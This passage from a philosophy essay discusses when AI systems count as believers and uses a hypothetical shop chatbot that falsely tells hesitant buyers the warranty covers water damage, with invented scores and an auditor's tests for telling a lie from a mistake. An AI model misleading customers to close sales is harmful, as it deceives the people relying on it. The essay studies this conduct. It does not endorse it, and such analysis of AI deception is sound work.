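Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour, but then mistakenly infer that an inner state is stored in the head and causes the behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that when we say someone acted "because" she believed something, we may be giving an explanation like Ryle's of the broken window. He also regards everyday categories as real enough even if they aren't natural kinds. The two therefore disagree mostly about how much it takes for a belief to count as real, and about whether consciousness matters to belief.

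Posłajko and Schwitzgebel disagree more about robots. Posłajko wants to be able to say that a system only seems to have beliefs, as Dennett did in 2023 when he called language models "counterfeit people". Posłajko imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, sometimes defends its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to reach goals someone has set for it, but has no motivations or plans of its own. He suggests that its web of dispositions is too thin for real belief. He thinks Schwitzgebel would accept it as a believer if its answers were consistent enough, though Schwitzgebel would probably say that it believes*.

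Posłajko is surely right that a believer needs desires. Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, mentions the believer's desires, as does Ruth Barcan Marcus's similar definition, and a thing with no desires could hardly satisfy it. But it is less clear why the desires have to be independent, since a butler who wants only what his employer wants can believe that the silver needs polishing.

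Posłajko, who calls these thoughts preliminary, adds that we should ask both whether we can call robots believers and whether doing so would help with our social and moral aims. This helps explain his higher bar. If calling something a believer encourages people to treat it as a companion or hold it responsible, we may want to reserve the word for systems with projects of their own. A nurse who only wants to know which drawer the robot will open doesn't have this reason to restrict the word.

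### One chatbot and three purposes

We can use an example to separate what we choose from what we don't. Suppose an electrical shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions and decides warranty claims. The warranty excludes water damage, and the chatbot always has the text available. Three people want to know whether the chatbot believes* that the warranty excludes water damage.

A customer is thinking of buying a kettle and wants an answer she can rely on. An engineer has to predict how many claims the chatbot will pay. A man has complained that the chatbot told him, just before he bought a radio, that the warranty covered water damage, and an auditor has to find out whether it lied.

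The table gives invented figures for how far the chatbot has each of four relevant dispositions, and the weights each person might choose. We calculate the scores as we did for Joe and Nina.

| Disposition | How far the chatbot has it | Customer's weight | Engineer's weight | Auditor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the exclusion when someone asks neutrally | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| States it to someone who is hesitating over a purchase | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | left out |
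| Turns down claims for water damage | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Keeps to it when someone disputes it | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With a cut-off of 0.65, the customer should say that the chatbot doesn't believe* the warranty excludes water damage, while the engineer and the auditor should say that it does. With a cut-off of 0.9, none of the three should say that it does. But the figures for the chatbot's dispositions are the same for everyone. If the engineer showed them to the customer, she would agree with them all and still not rely on what the chatbot told her about the kettle.

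The three people can also choose different words. The engineer might write "believes", "believes*" or just "predictably turns down claims for water damage". Smolin and Wilder evaluate belief ascriptions to models in purely predictive terms, and point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. It makes no difference to the engineer's purpose whether the sceptic is right.

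The weights are a matter of choice only within limits. Like Polly's father, the customer could misjudge her own purpose, for example by giving no weight to what the chatbot says to people hesitating over a purchase.

The auditor has a special reason to leave out that disposition and judge from the others, because she suspects that the chatbot's statements to hesitating customers are lies. If she counted them against its having the belief*, then the more often it misled people, the less likely she would be to conclude that it was lying. But if she excused them as attempts to deceive, she would be assuming what she wants to find out.

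### Whether the chatbot lied

The auditor needs to ask about belief to tell whether the chatbot lied or made a mistake. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note that language models tend to produce falsehoods "with great conviction", which people sometimes call lying and sometimes hallucinating. The chatbot made a mistake if it took its false statement to be true, but may have lied if it took the statement to be false. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treat the search for a lie detector as a search for a way to read a model's beliefs.

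Other researchers say the same about deception more generally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists deception among the ideas that depend on belief, and notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says we need to know what a model believes to tell whether it deceived someone strategically or only by reflex, and adopts Dennett's predictive account of belief for this purpose.

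This gives the auditor the engineer's standard, which is a sensible start but may be too general. The score of 0.86 describes the chatbot across many conversations, but the man with the radio had only one. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* stresses, models' beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals. The chatbot might usually believe* that the warranty excludes water damage but have lost this belief* while trying to sell a radio.

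The auditor could recreate the conversation many times. Whenever the chatbot says that the warranty covers water damage, she has the customer buy the radio and then, in the same conversation, report spilling tea on it. If the chatbot usually accepts the claim, its false statement fits what it goes on to do, and "mistake" is the better description. If it usually turns the claim down and cites the exclusion, that suggests it had the right information all along and told the customer something else. This isn't conclusive, because the word "claim" might have led it to consult the warranty for the first time.

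She also needs to know why the chatbot said something else. Models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and this one may have been playing an eager salesman. An actor would be excused because the audience knows not to rely on his lines, but the man with the radio didn't know the chatbot might be playing a role. The role might explain why the chatbot departed from its belief*, but it wouldn't make the statement any less misleading.

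If the tests show that the chatbot had the right information, used it elsewhere, and gave customers the wrong answer mainly when this helped make a sale, whether it lied still depends partly on what we mean by a lie. On the view we considered earlier, a liar asserts what she consciously judges to be false as she speaks, so a chatbot with no conscious experience couldn't lie. It could still lie*, that is, say what it believes* to be false in order to mislead someone.

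The auditor can choose between these words, but her readers will expect different things depending on which she uses. If she writes that the chatbot hallucinated, they may think it lacked the right information and that the shop should give it a clearer copy of the warranty. If she writes that it lied, they may blame the chatbot and forget the people who trained it to sell radios. She would do better to report what it told customers before and after they paid, and then explain her choice of word. The shop might prefer "hallucinated", but using that word wouldn't change what the chatbot tells the next customer.
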